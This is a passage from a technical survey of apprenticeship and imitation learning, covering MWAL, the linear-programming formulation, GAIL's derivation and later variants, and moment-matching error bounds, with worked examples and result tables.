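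The number of demonstrations needed also grows with ln k. For 95% confidence and the same accuracy, the theorem requires about 1,200 trajectories for 10 features and 2,120 for 1,000 features. Abbeel and Ng's corresponding bound has an extra factor of k. Syed and Schapire claimed no advantage in the number of demonstrations, however, because they believed their sharper analysis would also apply to the older algorithm.

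### Driving with a fast, a bad and an absent expert

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a similar simulator, where a car drives through random traffic on a three-lane motorway. The collision feature was 0 when the car was touching another car and ½ otherwise, and the off-road feature was 0 when it was on the grass and ½ otherwise. The third feature, speed, was ½, ¾ or 1 for the three possible speeds.

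One expert always drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road. A third test had no expert, and MWAL ran with μ_E set to zero, which makes it maximize the worst-case return.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
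| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both experts, including their faults, while MWAL improved on both. In his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) explains why the learner that watched the fast expert did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions. The true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case any slower driver would do worse than the expert.

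### Where the improvement comes from

The bad expert's demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing, since without them MWAL drove just as fast and still had no collisions and never left the road. It used the designer's knowledge that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad.

If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, the remedy is to include both the feature and its negation, so that the true weight can have either sign. But the reward player can then put half its weight on each, which makes the reward zero everywhere, and all policies tie. So v* cannot exceed zero, and since it is never negative, it is exactly zero. This is the trivial reward that Ng and Russell worried about, and one feature paired with its negation is enough to make it possible.

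Syed proves that an optimal learner must match the expert exactly on any feature that is included along with its negation. If the learner had more of the feature than the expert, it would score lower than the expert on the negated copy, and the reward player could put all its weight on that copy. Abbeel and Ng's assumptions amount to including the negation of every feature, so their learner can only mimic the expert.

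The two-state world shows this with the hesitant expert and two features, one equal to 1 in B and the other to −1 in B. At equal weights every policy ties, so suppose the planner returns the policy that moves at once. It exceeds the expert by 0.33 on the first feature and falls short by 0.33 on the second, so weight shifts to the second. B now has a negative reward, and the next policy stays in A. Its gaps are twice as large and in the opposite direction, so the weights shift past equality towards the first feature. The third policy moves at once again, which returns the weights to equality, and the cycle repeats. The learner moves at once in two rounds out of three, so the mixed policy reproduces the expert's visits exactly, although no single round's policy does. The guarantee applies to the mixed policy, not to the last one the planner returns.

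The fast expert already drives at top speed, so no policy can exceed it on the speed feature, and the reward player can hold the payoff to zero by choosing that feature. This makes v* zero even though the designer chose the correct sign for every feature. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the learner will do no worse than the expert, but MWAL's policy had roughly half as many collisions.

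The test with no expert has a similar tie. A car that never collides scores ½ per step on the collision feature, the same as the slowest car scores on speed. Careful driving therefore has the same worst-case score at slow and medium speed, and MWAL chose medium.

The likely reason is how the algorithm breaks ties. Its weights never reach zero, so the planner always picks the policy with fewer collisions when two are equally fast. Syed develops this into a theory of lexicographic optimality, in which a player first maximises its worst outcome, then its second worst, and so on. He proves that the multiplicative-weights algorithm finds such solutions, but only for games that meet certain technical conditions.

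### Solving the game with one linear program

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, found a way to solve the whole game at once. Abbeel and Ng had suggested something similar at the end of their 2004 paper. The unknowns are the occupancy measure ρ(s, a) and one extra number z:

maximise z, subject to z ≤ Σ ρ(s, a) φᵢ(s) − μ_E(i) for every feature i

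where the sum runs over all states and actions. The entries of ρ must also be non-negative and satisfy the flow constraints. The reward player has disappeared because, against a fixed policy, its best response is to put all its weight on the feature where the learner does worst. At the optimum z is therefore the worst gap, and its value is v*. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total visits to s then gives a single policy, so the learner doesn't have to draw from a mix.

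The same division turns any mixed policy into an ordinary policy with the same return for every reward function. We first average the occupancy measures of the mixed policy's components, then divide.

Syed and colleagues report speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude with the linear program. In the thesis, Syed measured how long each method took to reach 95% of an optimal expert's return on grids. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds and MWAL took 2,321. The advantage was smaller on a 256 by 256 grid with 64 features, where the linear program took 589 seconds and MWAL took 1,874. But the linear program needs the transition probabilities and a list of all states, whereas MWAL can use any planner that works in the environment.

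The faster method had a drawback when the expert was not optimal. Syed built three driving experts, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and measured average returns over 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

| Expert's strength | Expert | MWAL | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

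No learner can beat any of these experts on the expert's best feature, so v* is zero in all three cases and both methods have the same guarantee. The linear program returns some policy whose worst gap is as good as possible, but its objective does not reward improvement on the other features. MWAL improves them too, and Syed suspects that MWAL's lexicographic behaviour explains the difference.

### Later uses of the game

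MWAL solves a reinforcement learning problem in every round, which takes a lot of computation in large environments. Shani and colleagues replace the policy player's best response with a single mirror-descent step, so both players move gradually. The policy player raises the probability of actions with high estimated long-run value, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. After K episodes in an unknown environment, the learner's total shortfall against the expert is of the order of √K, plus a term proportional to K that shrinks with more demonstrations. On simulated control tasks, a neural-network version did about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, which replaces the hand-chosen features with a classifier.

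Each of these methods depends on accurately predicting the reward a new policy would get. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, show how these predictions can fail when the expert sees something the recordings omit. In their example, a driver reacts to the braking of the car in front and always keeps a safe distance. The data contain the driver's actions but not the braking, so both actions appear safe every time, and any policy looks acceptable to a learner playing the game. But a policy that always takes the same action keeps a safe distance only half the time.

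Their remedy uses a diagram of which variables influence which to restrict the learner to policies whose effects can be computed from the recorded data. The game over those policies is again a matrix game that MWAL can solve. When nothing is hidden, the learner can still outperform the expert. For example, if the driver keeps a safe distance 90% of the time and the designer knows that keeping a safe distance is good, the learner keeps it 100% of the time.

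The game also appears in the theory of language models. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions that have many correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Each training question comes with one correct answer, and the learner has to produce a correct answer to new questions, not necessarily the demonstrator's. The true reward function, which determines whether an answer is correct, belongs to a known finite set of candidates. If each candidate is treated as one feature, the problem becomes Syed and Schapire's game with a single step.

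Copying can fail here. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One candidate accepts only 0 and the other accepts both. If the first candidate is true, every demonstration answers 0, which fits both candidates. A learner that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations over all policies optimal for some candidate will reproduce the answers it has seen, but it can still answer 1 to every new question.

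Joshi and colleagues instead start each candidate with a weight of 1 and choose the answer whose accepting candidates have the largest total weight. In the example, both candidates accept 0 and only one accepts 1, so the learner answers correctly from the start. After each demonstration, the learner gives weight 0 to every candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts it but rejects the learner's own answer. As in MWAL, weight moves towards rewards under which the learner does worse than the expert.

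The learner is never told whether its own answers were right, yet the number of mistakes it makes is at most log₂ of the number of candidates. It chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so the candidates whose weight doubles had no more weight than those whose weight drops to zero, and the total never rises. The true candidate's weight doubles with each mistake and cannot exceed that total. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, while a plain majority vote among the candidates that fit the data can make at least 511 on some problems of that size.

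Joshi and colleagues' method also needs less data than the 2007 analysis would require. If the demonstrator is always right, the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error rate. Computation is the obstacle to using the algorithm on a real language model. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with N 32-bit parameters, the mistake bound is a manageable 32N, but the algorithm as written would have to store 2³²ᴺ weights.

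## Generative adversarial imitation learning (2016): a classifier supplies the reward

Abbeel and Ng, like Syed and Schapire, compare the learner with the expert on a list of hand-chosen features. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces the list with a neural network trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner gets more reward for pairs that the network rates as typical of the expert. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from a general result about what IRL achieves when its output is used to train a policy.

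### What IRL followed by reinforcement learning computes

Ho and Ermon analysed a procedure with two stages, in which IRL finds a reward r̃ and reinforcement learning then finds a policy for r̃. They added two terms to the imitation gap. One is the causal entropy H(π), the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s) along the policy's path, which is higher for policies that act more randomly. The other is a regulariser ψ(r), a convex penalty on rewards. "Convex" means that the penalty for the average of two rewards never exceeds the average of their penalties. The IRL stage solves

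max over r of [ J(π_E, r) − ψ(r) − max over π of ( J(π, r) + H(π) ) ]

and the reinforcement learning stage maximises J(π, r̃) + H(π). Ho and Ermon proved that the policy that comes out is the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)

Here ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner over state-action pairs, and ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ:

ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) r(s, a) − ψ(r) ]

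The sum is the imitation gap, so ψ* is the largest value of the gap minus the penalty that the reward player can achieve. Together, the two stages search for a policy whose visits are close to the expert's, and the penalty on rewards sets the measure of closeness.

The proof treats the problem as a game with the payoff

L(ρ, r) = Σ (ρ_E − ρ) r − ψ(r) − H(ρ)

where H(ρ) is the entropy of the one policy that has occupancy measure ρ. The reward player maximises L and the policy player minimises it. L is concave in r, because it is a linear term minus a convex penalty. It is strictly convex in ρ, because entropy is strictly concave in ρ. The valid occupancy measures form a bounded, convex set, so the minimax theorem applies:

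max over r of min over ρ of L = min over ρ of max over r of L

IRL solves the left side and returns r̃. Let ρ_A be the solution of the right side, the measure that minimises ψ*(ρ_E − ρ) − H(ρ). Since the two sides are equal, (ρ_A, r̃) is a saddle point of L, so ρ_A minimises L(ρ, r̃) over ρ. Reinforcement learning on r̃ minimises the same function without the terms Σ ρ_E r̃ and ψ(r̃), which do not depend on ρ and so do not affect the minimiser. Because L(ρ, r̃) is strictly convex in ρ, it has at most one minimiser, and reinforcement learning must arrive at ρ_A.

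The last step needs the entropy term. Without it, several policies can be optimal under r̃, as happened when MWAL learned from the hesitant expert, and reinforcement learning may return any of them.

If ψ is constant, the reward player can make the penalty for any mismatch in occupancy arbitrarily large, so the final policy must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The rewards then act as Lagrange multipliers for the constraints ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a), one for each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon therefore describe IRL as the dual of an occupancy-matching problem. Older IRL algorithms perform a kind of dual ascent. They fix the rewards, solve a reinforcement learning problem to find the best occupancy measure, and then adjust the rewards.

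Exact matching is also the wrong goal when demonstrations are few. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, and a learner that matched the sample exactly could never visit them, so the penalty has to allow some mismatch.

### Hand-chosen features as a special case

Suppose ψ is zero for rewards in some class C and infinite for all others. The conjugate ψ* is then the largest imitation gap over C. If C consists of the rewards w·φ with weights of length at most 1, the largest gap is ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖, the distance that Abbeel and Ng minimise. If the weights instead form a probability vector, the largest gap is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature, which is Syed and Schapire's objective. Apart from the entropy term, both methods are IRL followed by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that rules out nearly every reward.

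A small class of reward functions can fail to distinguish very different behaviours. Suppose the agent at the fork chooses between destinations B, C and D, and the only feature is "has left the fork". Every policy then has the same feature expectation, so a learner that goes to D has a gap of zero even though the expert always goes to B. Ho and Ermon explain such failures by separating the two stages. IRL has to encode the expert's behaviour as a reward in the class, and if no reward in the class explains that behaviour, reinforcement learning cannot recover it.

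Linear reward classes do have a practical advantage, because a short formula gives the best reward against the current policy. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) had already shown this in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm alternates between evaluating the formula and improving the policy by a gradient step, so it never solves a full reinforcement learning problem in an inner loop. It trained neural-network policies on tasks with over 600 continuous inputs. GAIL keeps this alternation and enlarges the class of rewards.

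### From a penalty to a classifier

GAIL allows any reward that is positive everywhere and uses the penalty

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E(s, a) [ r(s, a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s, a))) ]

with natural logarithms. The penalty grows without limit as the reward for one of the expert's pairs approaches zero, and it is lowest when every such reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Unlike a fixed class of features, it adapts to the demonstrations, because it is an average over them.

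When we put this penalty into the formula for ψ*, the term Σ ρ_E r cancels, which leaves

max over r of [ Σ ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − Σ ρ_π r ]

Now write D = 1 − e^(−r), so that r = −log(1 − D). As r ranges over the positive numbers, D ranges from 0 to 1, and the expression becomes

max over D of [ Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D) ]

This is the usual training objective for a classifier that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the expert and not the learner. Choosing a reward under GAIL's penalty is therefore the same problem as training a classifier, or discriminator. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, which changes only the notation.)

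The best D for each pair makes the slope of ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) zero. The slope is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), so

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a way to train a network to generate data, such as images, through the same contest. A classifier learns to separate real data from generated data, and the generator learns to produce data that the classifier cannot tell from real data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) derives the best classifier's score for two distributions p and q, which is −log 4 + 2 JS(p, q). JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the relative entropies of p and q from their midpoint (p + q)/2. It is zero only when p and q are equal.

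Discounted visits sum to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a distribution. GAIL's policy is therefore trained to minimise, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its visit distribution and the expert's, minus λH(π), where λ sets the weight of the entropy H(π). Ho and Ermon used λ = 0 in eight of their nine tasks.

In the two-state world with the original expert, which moves to B at once, a classifier that looks only at states gives these values against the hesitant learner:

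| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's visits | 1 | 1 |
| Learner's visits | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Best D | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Reward, −log(1 − D) | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The learner visits B less often than the expert does, so B has a higher reward, and reinforcement learning trains the learner to move there sooner. GAIL itself classifies state-action pairs rather than states alone, which gives a sharper signal. The expert never stays in A, so D and the reward are both 0 for staying in A. For moving from A and for staying in B, D is 0.60 and the reward is 0.92.

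Once the learner matches the expert, D is ½ and the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every pair they visit, so all policies that visit only those pairs earn the same reward. With λ = 0, even a constant reward of log 2 solves the IRL stage exactly, because it incurs the smallest possible penalty. GAIL's useful output is therefore the policy. As Kang points out, log(D/(1 − D)) equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which compares the expert with the current learner and does not give the reward that the expert was maximising.

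### The policy player's gradient

The policy player has to reduce

G(θ) = max over r of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π_θ, r) − ψ(r) ]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The best reward r* changes with θ, so the gradient of G might seem to require the derivative of r* with respect to θ. It does not. The bracket is at its maximum over r, so it is flat there, and a small shift in r changes it only by an amount of the order of the shift squared. To first order, only the direct effect of θ matters, with r* held fixed. Neither the expert's return nor the penalty contains θ, so

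∇G(θ) = −∇J(π_θ, r*)

Economists call this the envelope theorem. For state A in the table, the slope of the classifier's objective in D is 1/0.43 − 1.33/0.57. Both terms round to 2.33, so the objective is flat at that point.

The formula holds only when there is a single best reward. When two rewards tie, G can have a kink, with a different slope on each side. For example, if the expert is the hesitant one and the rewards in A and B can take any values between −1 and 1, the widest gap is twice the absolute difference in visits to B. This gap has a V-shaped minimum where the learner matches the expert. GAIL avoids such ties because its objective is strictly concave in D for every pair that the learner or the expert visits.

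What remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem: how does the return J(π_θ, r) change with θ when r is fixed? The probability of a trajectory τ is a product,

P(τ) = P(s₀) · π_θ(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π_θ(a₁|s₁) · …

and the return is Σ P(τ) R(τ), where R(τ) is the discounted reward along τ. The gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, so

∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting and transition probabilities do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero, and ∇log P(τ) is just the sum of ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) over time. Each of these terms multiplies the reward of the whole trajectory, but an action cannot affect rewards that came before it. The earlier rewards contribute zero on average, because the action probabilities in a state sum to 1 for every θ. Keeping only the later rewards gives the policy gradient:

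∇J = Σ ρ_π(s, a) ∇log π_θ(a|s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. ρ_π already includes the discount up to time t.

With the state rewards from the table, moving from A has Q = 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48, and staying for one more step has Q = 1.24. The learner's discounted visits to A are 1.33, so the slope of its return with respect to p, its probability of moving, is 1.33 × (1.48 − 1.24) = 0.32. With the classifier that uses state-action pairs, the slope is 1.63, about five times as large.

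The only derivative in the policy gradient is that of log π_θ. We can estimate everything else by running the policy and recording its actions and rewards. The environment can therefore be a black box, and the classifier's output is used only as a number. The classifier has to be differentiable in its weights only so that it can be trained. When a GAN generates images, the gradient passes from the classifier through the generated image into the generator. In imitation learning, the states the policy reaches also depend on the environment, which may have no usable derivatives.

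### The training loop

GAIL starts with a policy network and a classifier network, both with random weights, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the classifier's weights to increase the average of log D over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), estimate the policy gradient and take a trust-region step.

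Ho and colleagues explain that the last step needs care because estimates of the policy gradient are so noisy that the plain gradient method learns very slowly, or diverges if its updates are reasonably large. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises an estimate of the improvement while limiting the average relative entropy between the old and new action probabilities over the sampled states. The estimate assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, so it is reliable only when the two policies are similar.

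Neither player finds its best response. The classifier takes only one gradient step, which does not make it optimal, so r* and the gradient formula hold only approximately. A complete best response by the policy could move its visits further from the expert's. If the hesitant policy is again the expert and the learner moves to B at once, the state rewards are 0.85 in A and 0.51 in B, and the best policy for these rewards is to stay in A forever. That policy's visits are twice as far from the expert's as the learner's were. A small step instead makes the learner slightly more hesitant, and the incentive to change disappears when its visits match the expert's. MWAL handles overshooting by mixing the policies from all rounds, whereas GAIL keeps only the latest.

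### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, ranging in difficulty from balancing a pole on a cart, with 4 inputs and 2 possible actions, to making a humanoid run, with 376 inputs and 17 continuous controls. For each task, they trained an expert with TRPO on the true reward and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The imitators never received the true reward.

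The baselines were behavioural cloning and two versions of Ho and colleagues' algorithm, one with Abbeel and Ng's class of linear rewards and one with Syed and Schapire's. All policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. GAIL and the two linear methods had the same amount of interaction with the environment. The table shows the published average scores for six tasks, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. Each score is from the smallest set of demonstrations for that task.

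| Task (demonstrations) | Cloning | Abbeel–Ng class | Syed–Schapire class | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −4% | 21% | 27% | 101% |
| Hopper (4) | 1% | 100% | 86% | 101% |
| Walker (4) | 0% | 54% | 74% | 73% |
| Ant (4) | 39% | −46% | −132% | 76% |
| Humanoid (80) | 13% | 53% | 53% | 107% |
| Reacher (4) | 82% | – | – | −61% |

GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every setting. On the humanoid, it matched or slightly exceeded the expert with 80, 160 and 240 demonstrations, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240. The linear methods did worse than random on the four-legged Ant with every number of demonstrations. This fits Ho and Ermon's explanation that the reward class must be able to express the behaviour.

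GAIL and the linear methods score about the same on the three classic tasks, cart-pole, acrobot and mountain car. In Ho and Ermon's results, the Abbeel–Ng class is slightly ahead of GAIL in 4 of 12 settings and level in others, although they write that GAIL always did best on these tasks. The differences are well within the noise.

Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, is the clear exception. With 4 demonstrations, cloning scored 82% and GAIL did worse than random. A small entropy term (λ = 0.001) raised GAIL to 28%, a statistically significant improvement. With 11 demonstrations, both methods reached about 95%.

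The scores for the five larger tasks come from 50 test runs. For Reacher and the classic tasks, Ho and Ermon also averaged over seven policies trained from different random starting weights. The results for the larger tasks therefore give little evidence of how much performance varies between training runs. On Walker with 4 demonstrations, the standard deviation across test runs was more than half the average score.

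GAIL needs few expert demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. The smallest humanoid data set had about 4,000 state-action pairs from the expert, while the learner generated 75 million during training. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. They suggested initializing the policy with behavioral cloning to speed up training.

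### How researchers use and improve GAIL in 2025 and 2026

A decade later, GAIL is a standard baseline, and its classifier has become a component of larger systems. Much of this work is on humanoid robots, where engineers can write a reward for the task, such as keeping to a commanded speed, but find natural movement harder to specify. In adversarial motion priors (AMP), a classifier compares the robot's movements with recorded motion and supplies a second reward, for style. The classifier takes pairs of successive poses as input, without the actions between them, so it can be trained on recordings of people, which contain no motor commands. *DAMP* (2026) adds such a style reward to a task reward for walking. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) fits 90 clips of people dodging to a robot's body and trains a separate classifier for each of four directions.

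Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, gave the classifier short sequences of momentum, contact forces and the motion of the centre of mass, because poses carry little information about how to recover from a shove. The reference data come from a simplified physical model instead of human recordings. In simulation, the strongest push from which the robot still recovered 80% of the time was 16.7% stronger than with AMP, and recovery took about half as long. Tests on a real Unitree G1 robot were demonstrations without measurements. As in GAIL, the classifier affects the policy only through the reward, and no gradient passes through the simulator.

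The method is also used to train robot policies that take images and written instructions as input. *TAD* (2026) trains a student policy from a teacher's recorded trajectories, using a classifier's output as the reward.

Other researchers have changed the formula that converts D into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared several existing formulas and searched for a better one. They called the resulting method DAIL. These are the rewards in the two-state example, where D is 0.43 in A and 0.60 in B:

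| Formula | Method | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | GAIL | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| log D | A GAIL variant | −0.85 | −0.51 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | AIRL, a later method | −0.29 | 0.41 |
| D³/(D² + (1 − D)²) | DAIL | 0.15 | 0.42 |

All four favour B, but their signs matter when an episode can end early. If every step has a negative reward, a learner can do better by ending the episode as soon as possible. Chirra and colleagues think this is why log D and the AIRL formula did badly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. GAIL's rewards are always positive, even for poor behaviour. For a pair that the learner visits about seven times as often as the expert, GAIL's reward is 0.13 and DAIL's is 0.002. Chirra and colleagues suggest that rewarding near-random behaviour adds noise to GAIL's training.

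The DAIL formula came from an evolutionary search, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. Gradient methods were impractical because the gradients would have had to pass through an entire run of adversarial training. A language model combined and altered formulas written as code, and each formula's score depended on how close a policy trained with it came to the expert. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours on one game. The best formula raised returns on that game by 12.5% over GAIL and also beat GAIL on games and robot tasks outside the search. However, in tests of five classifier regularisation methods on three games, DAIL had the higher average with three methods and GAIL with two. DAIL also lacks GAIL's theoretical support, since its formula does not correspond to a divergence of the usual kind.

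*FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier with a flow-matching model, which generates data by gradually transforming random noise. They train one model on both the expert's pairs and the learner's. For a new pair, the model has one error for each source, indicating how unlike that source the pair is, and comparing the two errors gives D. A small, fast policy learns from this reward, with an extra penalty for straying from actions that the flow model generates. Wan and colleagues report that this policy generalises better than a flow-matching policy that only clones the expert, and is more robust to poor demonstrations.

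Work on reducing the amount of environment interaction GAIL needs centres on reusing old data. TRPO discards its samples after each policy update, and *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) proposes a learning algorithm that can store and reuse them. Kang is sceptical of dispensing with interaction altogether. According to later experiments that Kang cites, the whole advantage of ValueDice, an offline relative of GAIL, over a strong cloning baseline came from network design and regularisation.

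The GAIL variants listed in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) often aim to stabilise training, but stable training does not guarantee good behaviour. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game in which players steer pegs to hit a ball, GAIL trained smoothly and played badly. The classifier was right 55–60% of the time, and its loss of 0.68 was close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. Perfect imitation would produce nearly the same figures, so they cannot be used to tell whether the learner has succeeded. The classifier had learned something useful, because its output rose consistently as the peg got closer to the ball, which was also rewarded when the expert was trained. But the output varied so little that the policy did not exploit this signal. The researchers attribute the failure to their configuration and do not claim that it reflects a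 basic limit of GAIL.

For a single agent, matching the expert's state-action visits exactly guarantees the expert's return, whatever the policy would do in states it never reaches. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that in a game, behaviour in those states can matter a great deal, because another player can change its behaviour and steer play into states that no demonstration covered. The paper gives examples in which the learners match the experts' state-action visits exactly, yet one player could gain an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ) by deviating. If the experts' play reaches every state, an exact match of state-action visits removes the problem, but matching state visits alone does not. In one of the paper's cooperative games, two learners visit the same states as the experts but lose 1 point per step, while the experts gain two thirds of a point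 per step on average.

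## Moment matching (2021): how the choice of test functions bounds the error

GAIL and the methods before it differ mainly in which rewards the reward player may choose. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues extended this description to methods with no explicit reward, including behavioural cloning and DAgger. They describe each method as training the learner until no test function in a given family can distinguish the learner from the expert. The choice of family determines how fast the learner's loss can grow with the length of the task, and whether the method needs only recordings, an environment to practise in, or an expert to query.

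A test function f assigns a number to each state-action pair, and its moment is its expected value under a given policy. The paper drops discounting and considers tasks of T steps with rewards between −1 and 1, so returns in this section are undiscounted sums of rewards unless stated otherwise.

### The bound for rewards

Let F be a family of candidate rewards that contains the true reward r. Suppose training has reached a point where, for every f in F, the learner falls short of the expert by at most ε per step on average:

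(1/T) [J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)] ≤ ε

Since r belongs to F, the inequality holds for r too. Multiplying by T gives

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ εT

The learner does not need to identify which member of F is the true reward. The paper's version of the bound has an extra factor of 2 because it halves the functions to keep the payoffs between −1 and 1. The bound applies to every algorithm that reaches ε, regardless of the number of states, and its growth with T cannot be improved. Swamy and colleagues place GAIL in this class, although GAIL penalises rewards instead of confining them to a fixed range.

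### Three ways to write the same gap

Behavioural cloning compares actions, not rewards, so it needs a different way of writing the gap. Imagine that the expert starts a run and hands over to the learner after t steps. Handing over one step later replaces a single action of the learner's with one of the expert's. Adding up these replacements from t = 0 to T turns the expression for the learner's return into the expert's:

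J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) = Σₜ E[ Q^π(s, expert's action) − Q^π(s, learner's action) ]

The states s are those the expert reaches at step t, and Q^π is the expected reward from taking an action and then letting the learner continue. If the learner starts and the expert takes over, the same argument gives a sum over the states the learner reaches, with Q^π replaced by Q^E, the expected reward from taking an action and then letting the expert continue. These identities are the two directions of the performance difference lemma.

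In the two-state world with discounting restored, the hesitant learner's gap was (y − x)/3. The expert visits A once. Its action there is worth x + y if the learner takes over afterwards, and the learner's own choice is worth 1.33x + 0.67y, so the difference is (y − x)/3. In the other version, the learner makes 1.33 discounted visits to A and loses (y − x)/4 at each, which also gives (y − x)/3.

The true action values are unknown, so the reward player chooses the worst function from a family that contains them. This gives three classes of method:

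| Test functions | States on which they are compared | Access needed | Examples | Largest gap, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Learner's and expert's | Environment | GAIL | εT |
| Learner's action values | Expert's | Recordings only | Behavioural cloning, ValueDice | εT² |
| Expert's action values | Learner's | Environment and an expert to query | DAgger | εhT |

ε is the average error per step after scaling all the functions to the same range. An action value is the sum of up to T rewards, so undoing the scaling multiplies the error by T, and summing over T steps multiplies it by T again. The constant h, explained below, measures how much total reward one mistake can lose. The first two bounds are tight, but for the third, Swamy and colleagues prove only that the loss can reach the order of εT.

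ε measures something different in each row, so the rows do not mean that the same policy loses more under one method than another. Suppose an agent walks along a cliff for 100 steps. It loses 1 point for stepping off and 1 for every later step, since it cannot climb back up. A learner steps off at the start with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the expert, so its expected loss is 10. A reward-moment method includes the time spent at the bottom and measures an ε of 0.1. On the recorded states, the learner differs from the expert 10% of the time on one step out of 100, so ε is only 0.001. Both bounds give 10, but a training run that stops at ε = 0.01 would accept this policy if it used recordings and reject it if it used the environment.

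Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, concludes that to perform well, a learner needs either a simulator or an expert it can query, and that either one is enough. The bounds don't establish that either is necessary, because they leave open how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach a given ε. Foster and colleagues obtained their linear rate for cloning by bounding the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any point in a run. With n demonstrations, this chance falls in proportion to 1/n, and a departure adds at most order T to the loss, so the loss is of order T/n. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, even if it can query the expert and mistakes can be corrected with little loss. When the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², with or without queries.

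### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

The constant h describes how well the expert could recover from someone else's mistake. A problem is h-recoverable if, in every state s, for every action a and every allowed action-value function f of the expert,

|f(s, a) − E[f(s, expert's action)]| < h

So h limits the cost of one arbitrary action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

Suppose the two-state world gives 1 point per step in B and nothing in A, and a task of 100 steps starts in B. If the learner moves to A on the first step, an expert taking over there would move straight back, so the mistake loses 1 point. If A has no exit, the same mistake loses 99 points, because even the expert cannot return to B.

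If the learner takes the wrong action 1% of the time, its expected loss is about 1 point in the first world and 37 in the second. Over 200 steps, the losses are about 2 and 113. Querying the expert doesn't help in the second world, because nobody can correct a learner that has reached A. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such problems an error rate of κ in a single state can lead to a loss on the order of κT², even for learners that practise in the environment. The bound for reward moments still holds, but ε is now 0.37. To reduce ε to 0.01, the learner would have to make no more than about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

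Recoverability also depends on the test functions. If A and B have equal value under every allowed reward, falling into A does not reduce the reward, and h can be small even if A has no exit.

### How the players move

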